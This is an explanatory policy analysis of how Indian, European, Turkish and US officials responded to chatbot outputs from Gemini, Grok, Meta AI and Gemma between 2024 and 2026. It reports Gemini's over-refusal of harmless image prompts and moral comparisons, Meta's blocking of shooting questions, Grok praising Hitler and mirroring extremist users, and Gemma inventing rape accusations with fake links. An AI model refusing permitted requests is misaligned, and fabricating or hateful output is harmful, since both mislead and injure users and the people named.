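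If someone uploads a defamatory video to YouTube, the uploader is liable and section 79 normally protects Google. If a court finds that Google neglected its due diligence, Google loses that protection and the person defamed can sue it too. Losing safe harbour is not itself an offence, since another law must still make the content illegal. But a company that hosts millions of videos would find its potential liability hard to estimate. A court might not accept that a failing in Gemini removes YouTube's protection, but few companies would want to risk a ruling on the question.

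The ministry can use an advisory to exploit this fear without creating any new duty. It states what it thinks due diligence requires, and a company that disagrees risks a court later siding with the ministry. The government had described its advisories in much this way three weeks before the Gemini dispute. In a parliamentary reply published by the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house, it said it had "directed" intermediaries to follow the December advisory and that failing to observe the due-diligence duties would breach the IT Rules.

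### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

Chandrasekhar's charge depended on Rule 3(1)(b) covering Gemini's answer. Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer at Trilegal, told Scroll that the rule did not apply, because it deals with information from third parties, whereas a chatbot learns from millions of opinions and then composes its own reply. The rule's wording supports him, because it concerns what users post, and Gemini wrote the sentence about Modi.

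Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the technology policy site MediaNama, raised a separate difficulty. Gemini had answered in a private conversation, and the person who took the screenshot made the answer public, which would mean the chatbot had not published anything.

It is also unclear which kind of prohibited content the answer was supposed to be. Prateek Waghre, then head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that the IT Rules contain nothing about bias. The nearest category is misinformation, which the rules, as Tripathy summarises them, limited to content that was patently false or misleading, or that the government's own fact-check unit had identified as such. The answer reported how some experts describe a politician, which is hard to call patently false. The fact-check unit might still have identified it as false or misleading. However, the ministry did not formally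 designate the unit until 20 March, after both advisories, and the Bombay High Court struck down the provision behind it in September 2024, as Chambers' *Investing in AI in India Part 3* records.

Google faced legal risk either way. If Gemini is an intermediary, Google owes due diligence but can claim protection from liability under section 79. If Gemini isn't one, Rule 3(1)(b) does not apply, but Google loses that protection and could be directly liable for a defamatory answer, as a newspaper is for its articles. By arguing that Gemini isn't an intermediary, Google could therefore defeat the minister's charge but would give up its best defence in an ordinary lawsuit. This may be one reason Google responded by talking about reliability rather than the law, although it never explained its choice.

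Indian officials have since moved some way towards Narendran's position. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by an expert committee the ministry set up, says that section 79 immunity appears not to apply to many AI systems that generate or modify content, and recommends amending the IT Act to clarify how the law classifies them. The government has been more guarded in Parliament. In July 2026, more than two years after the Gemini dispute, the opposition MP Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries, the question on which the minister's charge had depended. The government still had no general answer. The minister Jitin Prasada replied that it depends on the service and the functions it performs, according to Outlook India's *Generative AI Safe Harbour Status Dependent On Function*.

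### The dispute over the ministry's power

Critics of the first advisory argued that the ministry had no authority to require permission for AI models, whatever the status of chatbots. Sinha argued that a notification can change the law, but an advisory only explains existing law and has no statutory force. No existing law required permission, so the requirement could not be an explanation of one, and the advisory cited no provision that would let the ministry introduce it.

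Tripathy thought section 87 of the IT Act, which empowers the government to make rules and issue guidelines for intermediaries, might be such a provision. She thought it might support much of the second advisory, which mainly applied existing duties to AI. But she considered the permission requirement an arguable overreach, because it amounted to a licensing system that Parliament had never authorised. The ministry had not said what an applicant should submit, who would decide or what standard a model had to meet.

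The government argued that the advisory added nothing to existing law. In his second post of 4 March, Chandrasekhar reminded companies that they already faced criminal liability and the loss of safe harbour if their AI enabled unlawful content. He described permission as a form of insurance that a cautious company could take out.

This is hard to reconcile with the text, which made permission a condition for offering the model at all. Sinha also could find no legal provision that would let a ministry shield a company from liability for breaking the law. He added that if permission was a benefit, the government had no obvious reason to withhold it from startups, which can least afford a lawsuit.

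The government's better argument, which applies to the second advisory, is that a ministry enforcing a rule can reasonably tell companies how it interprets that rule before taking anyone to court. Companies often ask for such guidance. Tripathy accepted that the second advisory might not be binding in itself, but warned that a company ignoring it could still breach the duties it described. This reasoning works for unlawful content and perhaps for election misinformation, but not for "any bias", because the rules contained no duty about bias for the ministry to explain.

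Critics also doubted that the ministry was concerned about unreliable AI in general. Three days after the minister's charge, the founder of the ride-hailing company Ola launched Krutrim, an Indian chatbot that soon produced many errors and fabrications. The Internet Governance Project noted that these received far less attention than Gemini's answer. Scroll mentioned that some Indian chatbots imitating Hindu deities praised Modi and criticised his opponents. An even-handed ban on political bias would have applied to them too. The contrast supports the critics' doubts but does not prove them right, because Google's products reach far more people and a ministry might sensibly begin with the largest company.

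Others saw the reversal as a strength. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024), a researcher at the National University of Singapore, praised the government for listening to objections and returning responsibility to the companies within two weeks. Parliament could hardly have repealed a bad law that fast. But a bill would have exposed the undefined terms before anyone had to comply with them, and the ministry's reversal left companies with a second document whose legal force was just as uncertain.

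### From advisories to a binding rule

For a while, India seemed likely to rely on persuasion. In the governance guidelines that the ministry unveiled on 5 November 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025), the committee concluded that the country did not need a separate AI law for the time being. It wanted the government to enforce existing laws, fill specific gaps with amendments and encourage voluntary commitments. It said that voluntary measures were not legally enforceable, but that some could become mandatory as the industry matured. It did not propose reviving government permission for new models.

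The ministry then turned part of its 2024 advisories into law. Amendments to the IT Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026 require labels and traceable metadata on realistic AI-generated sound, images and video. According to Mondaq's *AI And Accountability*, the ministry stated that text alone does not count. A text answer like Gemini's would need no label, although the ministry can still treat text as unlawful if it breaks another law. The government also cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content from 36 hours to three, according to Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026). This leaves companies little time to question whether a political post is illegal.

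The ministry proposed a larger change on 30 March 2026, when it published a draft Rule 3(4) that would oblige intermediaries to comply with its written advisories, clarifications, guidelines and similar documents. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) lists this compliance as part of the due diligence that section 79 requires. If the rule were adopted, a company could lose its safe harbour solely for ignoring an advisory.

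The proposal is good evidence that the 2024 advisories were not legally binding. The ministry called its amendments "clarificatory and procedural", but ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that no earlier rule had made safe harbour depend on following advisories, and that platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without a defined penalty. If the March 2024 advisory had already been binding, the ministry would have had little need for Rule 3(4).

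Under the draft, each direction would have to be in writing, name its legal basis and be consistent with the IT Act and the rules. The permission requirement of 1 March 2024 would probably have failed this test, since it named no legal basis. But the draft does not require a court to approve a direction before it takes effect, so a company that thought an advisory unlawful would have to obey it or risk losing its protection while it sued.

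Industry bodies representing social media companies asked the ministry to withdraw the rule. Dhruv Garg, of the Indian Governance and Policy Project, argued that a rule cannot create liabilities that its parent Act does not allow, whatever the government calls the document. But an official told the Hindustan Times (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*) that the ministry might bring Rule 3(4) into force before the other amendments. The ministry also planned a schedule separating binding advisories from general ones. The official said the ministry wanted to avoid a repeat of its difficulties with X in January 2026, when it had sent the company a strongly worded letter about sexually explicit images made with Grok. The immediate reason for the rule was thus a much less contested harm than political bias, but nothing in the quoted wording limits the rule to such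 harms.

The rule would affect chatbot developers unevenly. If the 2025 committee is right that generative systems mostly fall outside section 79, a company that offers only a chatbot has no safe harbour to lose. Google, Meta and X also host large amounts of users' content, so the threat of losing safe harbour could be much more serious for them.

The ministry has also used advisories to protect users. On 30 November 2026 it asked platforms to tell people when they restrict a post or account because of a government takedown notice, and to name the authority and the law behind it. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* reports that the request came after the Punjab and Haryana High Court quashed a notice that had led Meta to block a news company's page. Unlike the user in that case, Google had no formal notice to challenge, only a minister's posts and an advisory that did not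 mention its product.

### How India, Poland and Turkey reacted to Grok

The Indian ministry was more cautious in March 2025, when it talked to X about Grok's replies without sending a notice or naming a law, whereas Chandrasekhar had named a rule almost at once in the Gemini case. The legal case against Grok was, if anything, easier to make. Grok posts its replies publicly on X, so Pahwa's point about private conversations would not have helped the company, and X is plainly an intermediary for its users' posts. Officials did not explain the difference, but the ministry may have learned from the criticism in 2024, and no national election was approaching.

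In July 2025 Grok produced crude insults about several Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, said he would report the chatbot to the European Commission. His remark had no legal force, but the Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, and can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Gawkowski was asking another authority to use a power he lacked, whereas Chandrasekhar's ministry both interpreted the rules and threatened companies with the consequences of breaking them.

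Turkey was the only country where the reaction led to a court order under existing law, after Grok's posts about President Erdogan. It already had an internet law that allowed courts to block content and a criminal law against insulting the president, so the authorities didn't need an advisory. The order was far more coercive than anything India did to Google in 2024, but it cited a law, and the company could appeal the decision. It also covered only posts that Grok had already written, leaving xAI to work out how the chatbot should answer future questions about Erdogan.

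## The congressional inquiry: Gemini's images of historical figures

Google was already in a bigger dispute over Gemini in the United States when Rajeev Chandrasekhar accused it of breaking Indian law on 23 February 2024. A day earlier, it had stopped the chatbot from making pictures of people because users had found it depicting America's Founding Fathers as people of colour. In March the chairman of a House committee demanded documents from Google, and in June three senators sent it questions. None of them could order Google to change Gemini, but the committee could force it to hand over records.

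### What Gemini produced

Google had added image generation to the Gemini app about three weeks before the complaints spread. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that on 21 February people began posting pictures in which Founding Fathers, colonial figures and a pope were people of colour. One user found that asking for more historical accuracy made the pictures less accurate. Another said every attempt to get a picture of a white man failed. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers. Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist".

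Many people got similar results from different requests, and Google confirmed the fault, so the complaint did not depend on a single screenshot. The posts could not show how often the fault occurred.

Users also objected to some of Gemini's written answers. In one, it would not acknowledge that Hamas is a designated terrorist organisation, and in another it declined to say whether Adolf Hitler's atrocities or Musk's memes had done more harm to humanity. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the chatbot's responses "completely unacceptable" in a memo to staff, but the company's public explanation dealt almost entirely with the pictures.

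### Why the pictures were wrong

Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave that explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Gemini's image feature used a separate Google model, Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of image generators, such as producing violent or sexually explicit pictures. It had also tuned the feature to show a range of people so that it would work for users around the world.

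A range of ethnicities is useful when a request doesn't specify one, such as a request for a picture of a person walking a dog. If most of the dog walkers in a model's training pictures are white, the model may draw a white one nearly every time. Tuning can counteract this, but it should stop doing so when the request makes the person's ethnicity clear, either in words ("a white veterinarian with a dog") or through its historical setting, as with German soldiers in 1943. Raghavan wrote that Google's tuning had failed to account for such cases.

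Raghavan described a separate fault that made Gemini refuse requests. Over time, he said, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, and it treated harmless prompts as sensitive. This would explain why some users could not get pictures of white people at all. He denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group.

Raghavan did not say whether Google had retrained Imagen 2 or had Gemini add instructions about diversity to each request before passing it on. He also did not explain what had made the model more cautious over time.

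Google kept the aim behind the tuning. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, said the company would keep varying the people in pictures made from open-ended prompts but adjust the feature for historical subjects, Morris reports. Google therefore admitted to applying a sound policy too widely, while many of its critics objected to the policy itself.

The pause on images of people lasted about six months. In late August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that the feature would return with a newer model, Imagen 3. Paying subscribers got it before free users, initially only in English, according to 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*. Google said it had improved its tests and made technical changes. It also ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable individuals and any depiction of minors. The ban on identifiable people would presumably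 block photorealistic images of George Washington, whatever race he was shown as, but the historical accuracy of an unnamed Viking or pope would still depend on the model.

### Jordan's letter to Alphabet

On 2 March 2024, nine days after Google paused the feature, Jim Jordan wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Jordan is an Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee. The pause cannot have been a response to his letter, though Google may well have expected trouble in Washington. In its announcement, the House Judiciary Committee (2024) listed four sets of documents that he wanted:

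- records of the inputs and content moderation behind Gemini's images, including any about promoting diversity, equity or inclusion
- the same records for Gemini's text
- communications between Alphabet and the executive branch about developing AI models or moderating Gemini's content
- communications with anyone outside the executive branch about decisions on those subjects

Jordan also asked for transcribed interviews with Krawczyk and with Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation team. In these interviews, committee staff and members question a witness in private and keep a written record. Witnesses attend voluntarily unless the committee subpoenas them.

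Jordan relied on a subpoena that the committee had issued on 15 February 2023, months before Google released any Gemini model. The committee was investigating whether the executive branch had coerced technology companies, or colluded with them, to censor Americans' speech, and Jordan argued that Gemini fell within the subpoena's scope. If he was right, Alphabet was already legally required to produce the documents the letter described. The argument is straightforward for messages between Google and government officials, but less so for Google's internal records about diversity, which could exist even if no official had contacted the company.

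Jordan's committee used two public documents to link the pictures to the government. The first was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, whose stated aims included advancing equity. The second was Google's later technical report on its new models. *Gemini* (2023) described tests by outside groups. According to the committee, Google had selected these groups for their "alignment" with the order and with the White House commitments, voluntary safety promises that AI companies made in 2023. The testers had helped Google look for "representational harms", or unfair or stereotyped portrayals of groups of people. The committee suggested that the pictures resulted from this work, and that the White House might have used Google to censor speech that it could not lawfully censor itself.

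The committee misdescribed how Google chose the groups. Google wrote that it had selected them for their expertise in areas including those covered by the order, the commitments and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. Most of these areas were unrelated to diversity, such as cybersecurity, chemical and nuclear risks, and whether a model could copy itself without human help. Expertise in a subject covered by the order did not imply agreement with the president. The groups designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently of Google.

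The groups also did not test Imagen 2, the system that produced the images. Google gave them a December 2023 version of Gemini Ultra, which they could question through a chat window or a programming interface. Google's own tests for representational harm covered Gemini's text and its descriptions of pictures and videos. Gemini could still have affected the images if it rewrote users' requests before passing them to Imagen 2, but Google's description of the outside tests does not mention image generation.

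The evidence supports a weaker version of the committee's theory. White House documents helped define the risks that Google asked outsiders to examine, including representational harm. That influence over a list of topics is not evidence that an official asked for more diverse pictures, or that Google tuned the image feature to please one. Krawczyk attributed the design to Google's worldwide users and its AI principles, which the company had published in 2018, before Biden took office. Google also had a commercial reason to avoid a product that drew nearly everyone as white.

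Google's public account cannot rule out government pressure, because the company would have had little reason to disclose it. Jordan's request for communications with the executive branch was a sensible way to check. His requests about diversity policy were harder to justify on the same grounds, because the answers could embarrass Google without revealing anything about the government.

### The senators' questions

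Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, wrote to Pichai on 3 June 2024. Mike Lee and JD Vance, then a senator, also signed the letter (Office of Senator Lummis, 2024). It was milder than Jordan's and did not mention the Biden administration. The senators praised Google's quick response to the faulty images. They mainly objected that more than three months later, the company had made no public statement about the text answers on Hamas and on Musk and Hitler. Meanwhile, Google had continued adding Gemini to its messaging app.

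They were largely right that Raghavan had not addressed Gemini's text answers. He had warned in general terms that they could be unreliable on current events and "hot-button topics", but he had not discussed any particular answer or said how Google would correct one. Google offered much the same defence in India a day later.

The senators asked whether Google had known about the problems before it released Gemini and, if so, why it released the chatbot anyway. According to Google's technical report, 164 employees in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations before the release of Gemini Advanced, the paid version, and Google ran separate tests for neutrality on sensitive topics. The company had therefore looked for political problems, but the report does not state whether the testers saw the answers that later caused complaints.

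The senators then asked for a plain explanation of the decisions behind the outputs and for changes to training that would catch such faults in future. Most pointedly, they asked whether Google would commit to putting factual accuracy ahead of ideological viewpoints when it trained and fine-tuned its models. Other questions went beyond the viral answers, covering the privacy of users' conversations, Google's data deal with Reddit, reported payments to publishers who used its AI tools to write articles, and warnings for users.

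A commitment to accuracy would have helped with some of the complaints, since it is known what 18th-century American statesmen looked like and anyone can look up whether the United States lists Hamas as a terrorist organisation. It would have helped less with the question about Hitler and Musk. Nearly everyone would call the comparison absurd, but the question asks for a moral judgement, and Gemini had declined to give one, not made a false statement. Google could have promised accuracy and still let its chatbot refuse every comparison between public figures. The promise would also have been hard to check, since the senators did not propose a test.

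### What Congress can compel

The senators "respectfully" requested answers. They set no deadline and cited no legal power, because individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to reply. All three belonged to the Senate's minority party at the time, so none chaired a committee that could issue a subpoena. Their letter still had some force, because senators can propose laws, question executives at hearings and attract press coverage, and a company may expect the minority party to win a majority later. Other legislators have since sent developers similar letters about particular chatbot answers.

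A committee has stronger powers. House committees commonly allow their chair to issue a subpoena without a vote. If the recipient refuses, the committee can recommend that the full House hold the recipient in contempt. The House can then ask a court to order compliance or refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution, which can lead to up to a year in prison.

This procedure doesn't always work. In May 2024, the House Oversight Committee (2024) recommended holding Attorney General Merrick Garland in contempt for refusing to comply with one of its subpoenas. The House did so the following month, but the Justice Department, which Garland ran, declined to prosecute. A technology company cannot count on such protection, particularly when the president and the committee's chair belong to the same party.

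Committees may seek information that could help Congress make laws or oversee how the government applies them. In a September 2025 letter about a subpoena to an employee of ActBlue, a Democratic fundraising platform, the House Judiciary Committee (2025) described Congress's investigative power as "broad and indispensable". In its view, this power covers existing laws, proposed laws and defects in the country's social, economic or political system. An inquiry into a chatbot used by millions of people would easily fall within the power as the committee describes it. But to ban an answer or fine a developer for political slant, Congress would have to pass a law.

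### From Gemini to 16 companies

A year after the Gemini letter, Jordan extended the inquiry to much of the AI industry. On 13 March 2025 he wrote to Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The list included several companies not mainly known for chatbots but omitted Musk's xAI, which offered a chatbot.

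Jordan wanted the companies' communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content. The committee said it would use them to prepare legislation protecting civil liberties, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The request covered five years and included messages about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. Both phrases can describe ordinary civil-rights concerns, such as software that rejects job applicants because of their race, or an effort to change a chatbot's politics, so a company's records would need careful reading to establish which was meant.

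The House Judiciary Committee's 16 demands were letters, though Engadget and Platformer called them subpoenas. The committee's announcement called them letters, as did Billy House (2025) of Bloomberg in *Key House Republican Pushes Apple, Microsoft in Online Censorship Fight*. The strongest evidence is *Letters*, the committee's list of its correspondence, which marks other demands from the same weeks as subpoenas but not these.

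The mistake is understandable because the committee had subpoenaed Alphabet only a week earlier. *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent* (Goba, 2025) reports that this subpoena sought communications from or about the executive branch. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so the 2023 subpoena that Jordan had used for Gemini no longer bound the company. The table lists the committee's main demands.

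| Date | Form | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2023 | Subpoena | Alphabet | The executive branch's influence on online speech |
| 2 March 2024 | Letter relying on the 2023 subpoena | Alphabet | Gemini's images and text |
| 26 February 2025 | Subpoenas | Eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta and X | Foreign censorship of American speech |
| 6 March 2025 | Subpoena | Alphabet | An alleged censorship campaign with the Biden administration |
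| 13 March 2025 | Letters | 16 companies | Pressure from the Biden administration on AI companies |
| 16 March 2026 | Letters about existing subpoenas | Ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI | Communications with foreign governments |

Anthropic or OpenAI could have refused the March 2025 letter's requests without risking contempt, because Jordan would first have had to issue a subpoena, though they knew he could. Alphabet was in a weaker position because the 6 March subpoena probably already covered some of the messages the letter requested.

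### What the inquiry found

The most important admission came from Alphabet and concerned YouTube. On 23 September 2025, an Alphabet lawyer wrote to Jordan that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed the company over users' posts about COVID-19 that did not break its rules. Reason (2025) quotes the lawyer as adding that the administration had created a "political atmosphere" meant to influence technology companies. The lawyer also wrote that Alphabet had continued to set and enforce its policies independently.

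The admission about COVID-19 videos makes it more believable that officials might also have pressed Google about AI, but it does not show that they did. Removing a user's video and tuning an image generator are different decisions, and different staff may well make each one. The admission also does little to explain why Gemini drew Black Vikings.

Democrats on the committee disputed even the claim that YouTube had been pressured. Jamie Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, told YouTube's chief executive that the letter "reads like a coerced confession". He wrote that 20 Alphabet employees had testified to the committee, under threat of prosecution for false statements, and that none had described coercion or undue pressure from the Biden administration. He also noted that within days of the letter YouTube had agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Donald Trump's lawsuit over the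 suspension of his account, and he asked what the Trump administration had promised or threatened.

The contradiction is smaller than Raskin suggested. Alphabet's lawyer wrote that officials had "pressed" the company, which could be true even if employees did not feel coerced. Several of the answers Raskin quoted were variations on "not that I can recall", which is weaker than a denial. But some witnesses said they remembered no pressure at all, and the lawyer's more critical account of the Biden administration came just as Alphabet was settling with Biden's successor. The timing is suspicious, though it doesn't prove that anyone threatened the company.

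By 2026 the committee had turned its attention to foreign governments. On 16 March Jordan reminded ten companies that the committee's subpoenas required them to hand over their communications with the European Commission and EU member states, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). The ten included OpenAI and xAI, so at least two chatbot developers now faced subpoenas rather than just letters. The committee said companies had already produced thousands of documents. Its list of correspondence up to July 2026 includes no further letter about Gemini's images or the Biden administration's dealings with AI companies, though the committee may have pursued either subject in other ways.

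### Whether the inquiry was itself pressure

Critics found it ironic that Jordan, a powerful official, was using letters and subpoenas to find out whether other powerful officials had pressured technology companies. By using the phrase "coerced confession," Raskin accused the committee of the kind of coercion it was investigating. Platformer described the March 2025 letters as part of a broader Republican effort to show that technology companies disadvantage right-wing views. It added that Missouri's attorney general soon made the opposite complaint, that chatbot developers were not censoring their models enough on the subject of Trump. A company trying to satisfy both could conclude that it was safest to produce answers Republicans liked.

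The committee's defence is that it asked for information, not for different answers. It cited its authority to investigate and a plan to legislate, both normal parts of Congress's work. A practical argument also supports the inquiry, because so much jawboning happens in private that the public may learn about it only if somebody with legal power demands the records.

This defence works well for the requests about government communications, which a committee could make of any administration and any company. It is weaker for the demand that Google hand over its records on promoting diversity in Gemini. If Google chose that policy without government involvement, the committee was investigating a private company's editorial choice, and every recipient could see which choice had drawn its attention. Whether such scrutiny is legally coercive depends on the Supreme Court's rulings about threats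 from officials. A developer might reasonably drop the policy to avoid the scrutiny, even though Jordan had not asked for that.

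## Letters to developers about particular answers, 2024 to 2026

Most American officials who objected to a chatbot's answers could only send letters, though Jim Jordan could rely on a subpoena when he asked Alphabet for records about Gemini. Some officials complained about factual errors that anyone could verify. Others objected to a judgement the chatbot had made or to the side it seemed to favour. Several treated a plain error as proof of political bias, which requires much more evidence.

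### Grok and the ballot deadlines, August 2024

On 21 July 2024, within hours of President Biden's withdrawal from the election, people began sharing Grok's false answer that the ballot deadline had already passed in nine states, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas. The answer implied that the Democrats could not put Kamala Harris on the ballot there, but all nine states still allowed parties to change their presidential candidates.

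On 5 August 2024, the top election officials of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Elon Musk about an incorrect answer from Grok, which the chatbot had kept repeating until 31 July (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). Grok carried a disclaimer and was available only to paying subscribers to X at the time, but the officials said that copies of the answer had reached millions of people.

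CNN's *Election officials urge Elon Musk to stop his AI chatbot* called the group bipartisan, though it consisted of four Democrats and only one Republican, Al Schmidt of Pennsylvania, who served under a Democratic governor. The remaining four states on Grok's list had Republican secretaries of state, none of whom signed.

The officials' one request was that Grok send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a voting information site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State. They pointed out that ChatGPT already did this under a partnership between OpenAI and the association. They also reminded Musk of his promise to make the platform the world's most accurate source of information.

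The secretaries of state cited no law and threatened no penalty in their letter, which was close to pure persuasion. They run elections but have no general authority over chatbots, so the letter's influence came from publicity and from the officials' knowledge of their own deadlines.

By 26 August, X had changed Grok to direct users to the federal site Vote.gov for accurate information before answering election questions (Fernando, 2024, *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot*). The officials had requested a different site, but they called both trustworthy and thanked the company. X did not comment, so its reasons are unknown, but the letter is the most likely cause because the change came within three weeks and closely resembled the request.

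The officials' letter could not have caused X to correct the deadlines, because X had done so five days earlier. The new link did not make Grok's own answers more accurate, and they still appeared below it. Fernando notes that the link also did nothing about the fake pictures of Harris and Trump people were making with Grok.

### Meta AI and the attempt to kill Donald Trump, August 2024

On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. The New York Post later reported that when asked whether the assassination attempt was fictional, Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, replied that there had been "no real assassination attempt" and added that there was no credible report of one. Other prompts produced accurate accounts of the shooting, according to The Washington Times (2024).

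James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee, announced an investigation on 14 August. He wrote to Meta about its chatbot and to Google about its search suggestions, which had included the assassination attempts on Harry Truman and Gerald Ford but not the one on Trump. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Seeks Information from Google and Meta on Potential Censorship* (2024), he wanted to know whether the cause was a technical error, a safety policy or an intent to mislead.

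Meta had already explained its chatbot's behavior two weeks earlier, in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (Kaplan, 2024). Kaplan, the company's head of global policy, wrote that chatbots are unreliable on breaking news because it happens after their training, so Meta had programmed its chatbot not to answer questions about the shooting. Users complained that it refused to discuss the subject. Meta then updated the answers, which Kaplan admitted it should have done sooner, but in a small number of cases the chatbot still gave false information, including claims that the attack had never happened.

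Meta got into trouble twice, first for deliberately blocking answers about the shooting and then for its chatbot's unintended errors. The same week, its systems also put a fact-check label on a genuine photograph of Trump after the shooting because it closely resembled a doctored one. Kaplan denied that bias had caused any of this but said he understood why people might suspect it. His explanation is plausible, since a model trained before 13 July would have had no information about the shooting. But outsiders could not verify Meta's account of why it kept the block in place so long.

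Comer said he appreciated the explanation, but he asked for much more than he needed to check it. He gave Meta until 28 August to produce its internal policies and documents on how it designed, reviewed, managed and updated the chatbot, including how it avoided results it considered harmful. His committee could issue a subpoena if Meta refused.

Google's side of the inquiry is better documented because another Republican, Senator Roger Marshall, had sent the company a similar letter and published its reply. Google told him that its systems blocked search suggestions about hypothetical violence against current politicians, and that nobody had updated them after the real attack. It said it had since improved the whole feature rather than fixing one suggestion by hand. Marshall complained that Google had called the shooting "hypothetical", but he misread the reply, in which Google blamed an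 out-of-date system for treating the shooting that way. He demanded that Google's executives testify under oath.

In September, Mace (2024), a Republican on Comer's committee, cited the inquiry into Meta AI in a letter to the White House about social media companies' influence on the election. The committee does not appear to have published Meta's documents or any findings about the chatbot.

### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

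On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had "significantly" improved Grok. Four days later the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler on X for hours, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked a Jewish surname to hatred of white people. It also wrote violent rape fantasies about a named user and gave advice on breaking into his house.

Two groups of legislators wrote to Musk. Representatives Tom Suozzi, Josh Gottheimer and Don Bacon led the first letter, published on 11 July in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, 2025). Bacon was the only Republican among its 20 signatories. Fourteen senators and two House members sent the second letter, dated 21 July (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). Senator James Lankford and Representative Chris Smith were the only Republicans among them.

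The House members asked xAI to delete the posts that were still online and to explain exactly what it had changed in the model, its training data, its fine-tuning or its moderation. They relied partly on Grok's own explanation that "Elon's recent tweaks" had weakened its "woke filters". This is poor evidence, because a chatbot normally cannot inspect its own code. Asking xAI was still reasonable, because the company could check what had changed.

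The senators' group focused on testing. In May, Grok had expressed doubt that the Nazis murdered six million Jews, and xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised new checks on changes to Grok's instructions. The group asked what those checks were, whether xAI had seen any warning signs before the May and July updates, and, if so, why it had released them anyway. They asked for a reply by 11 August, while the House members had set no deadline.

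Neither letter mentioned a subpoena or a law that xAI might have broken. Most of the signatories belonged to the minority party in both chambers, so they could not easily have forced the company to answer. Some Democrats also tried to influence one of xAI's customers, the Pentagon. Ten Jewish House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about its $200 million contract with xAI, asking whether Musk could personally alter the answers the military would receive. The department went ahead anyway. Jewish Insider reports that six Democratic senators later objected to its decision to use Grok on its networks.

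xAI apologised publicly in July for Grok's "horrific behavior" and blamed an update to code that was separate from the language model, according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, gave the House members a fuller explanation in August, in a letter that Jewish Insider obtained. She wrote that a change made the day before the posts had accidentally reactivated old instructions. These told Grok to "tell it like it is", without worrying about political correctness, and to match the tone of the user it was answering. When extremists posted, Grok therefore copied them.

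Lim called this "a bug, plain and simple". She said xAI had deleted the instructions, added tests before each release and published data about the bot for outsiders to examine. Suozzi said he was encouraged by such a thorough response. No reply to the senators' group appears to be public.

The explanation fits how system prompts work, but it left open one of the House members' best questions, whether xAI had trained Grok on material promoting Nazi ideology. Lim replied that the incident involved no change to the training data, but she did not say what the data already contained. Instructions to copy a user's tone can only bring out language that the model has already learned to produce. She also did not explain why instructions that xAI had abandoned were still in its code two months after it had promised tighter control over such changes.

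### Gemma's invented accusation, October and November 2025

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first raised Gemma on 29 October 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about how the government had informally pressured technology companies into silencing Americans. In an exchange published by Capitol Releases, she told Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, that Gemma had falsely described the conservative activist Robby Starbuck as accused of child rape and had claimed that she defended him. Erickson said that such "hallucinations", or invented statements, were a known problem that Google was working to reduce.

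The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about another example. Asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma had replied that a state trooper accused her of pressing him to obtain drugs for her and of non-consensual acts during her 1987 campaign for the state senate. There was no such trooper or accusation, her campaign took place in 1998, and the supporting links to news articles that Gemma supplied led to error pages or unrelated stories.

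Blackburn gave Google a week to explain how this had happened and whether the training data, the fine-tuning or the software that runs the model was responsible. She also asked what tests and filters should have prevented it, how Google would remove the false material, and what it had done to eliminate political bias from Gemma. She closed by telling Google to "shut it down until you can control it."

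She had more leverage than most individual legislators. She belonged to the Senate's majority party and sat on a committee that could question Google's executives in public, as she had just done. She also called the answer "an act of defamation", and a person can sue for defamation without help from Congress.

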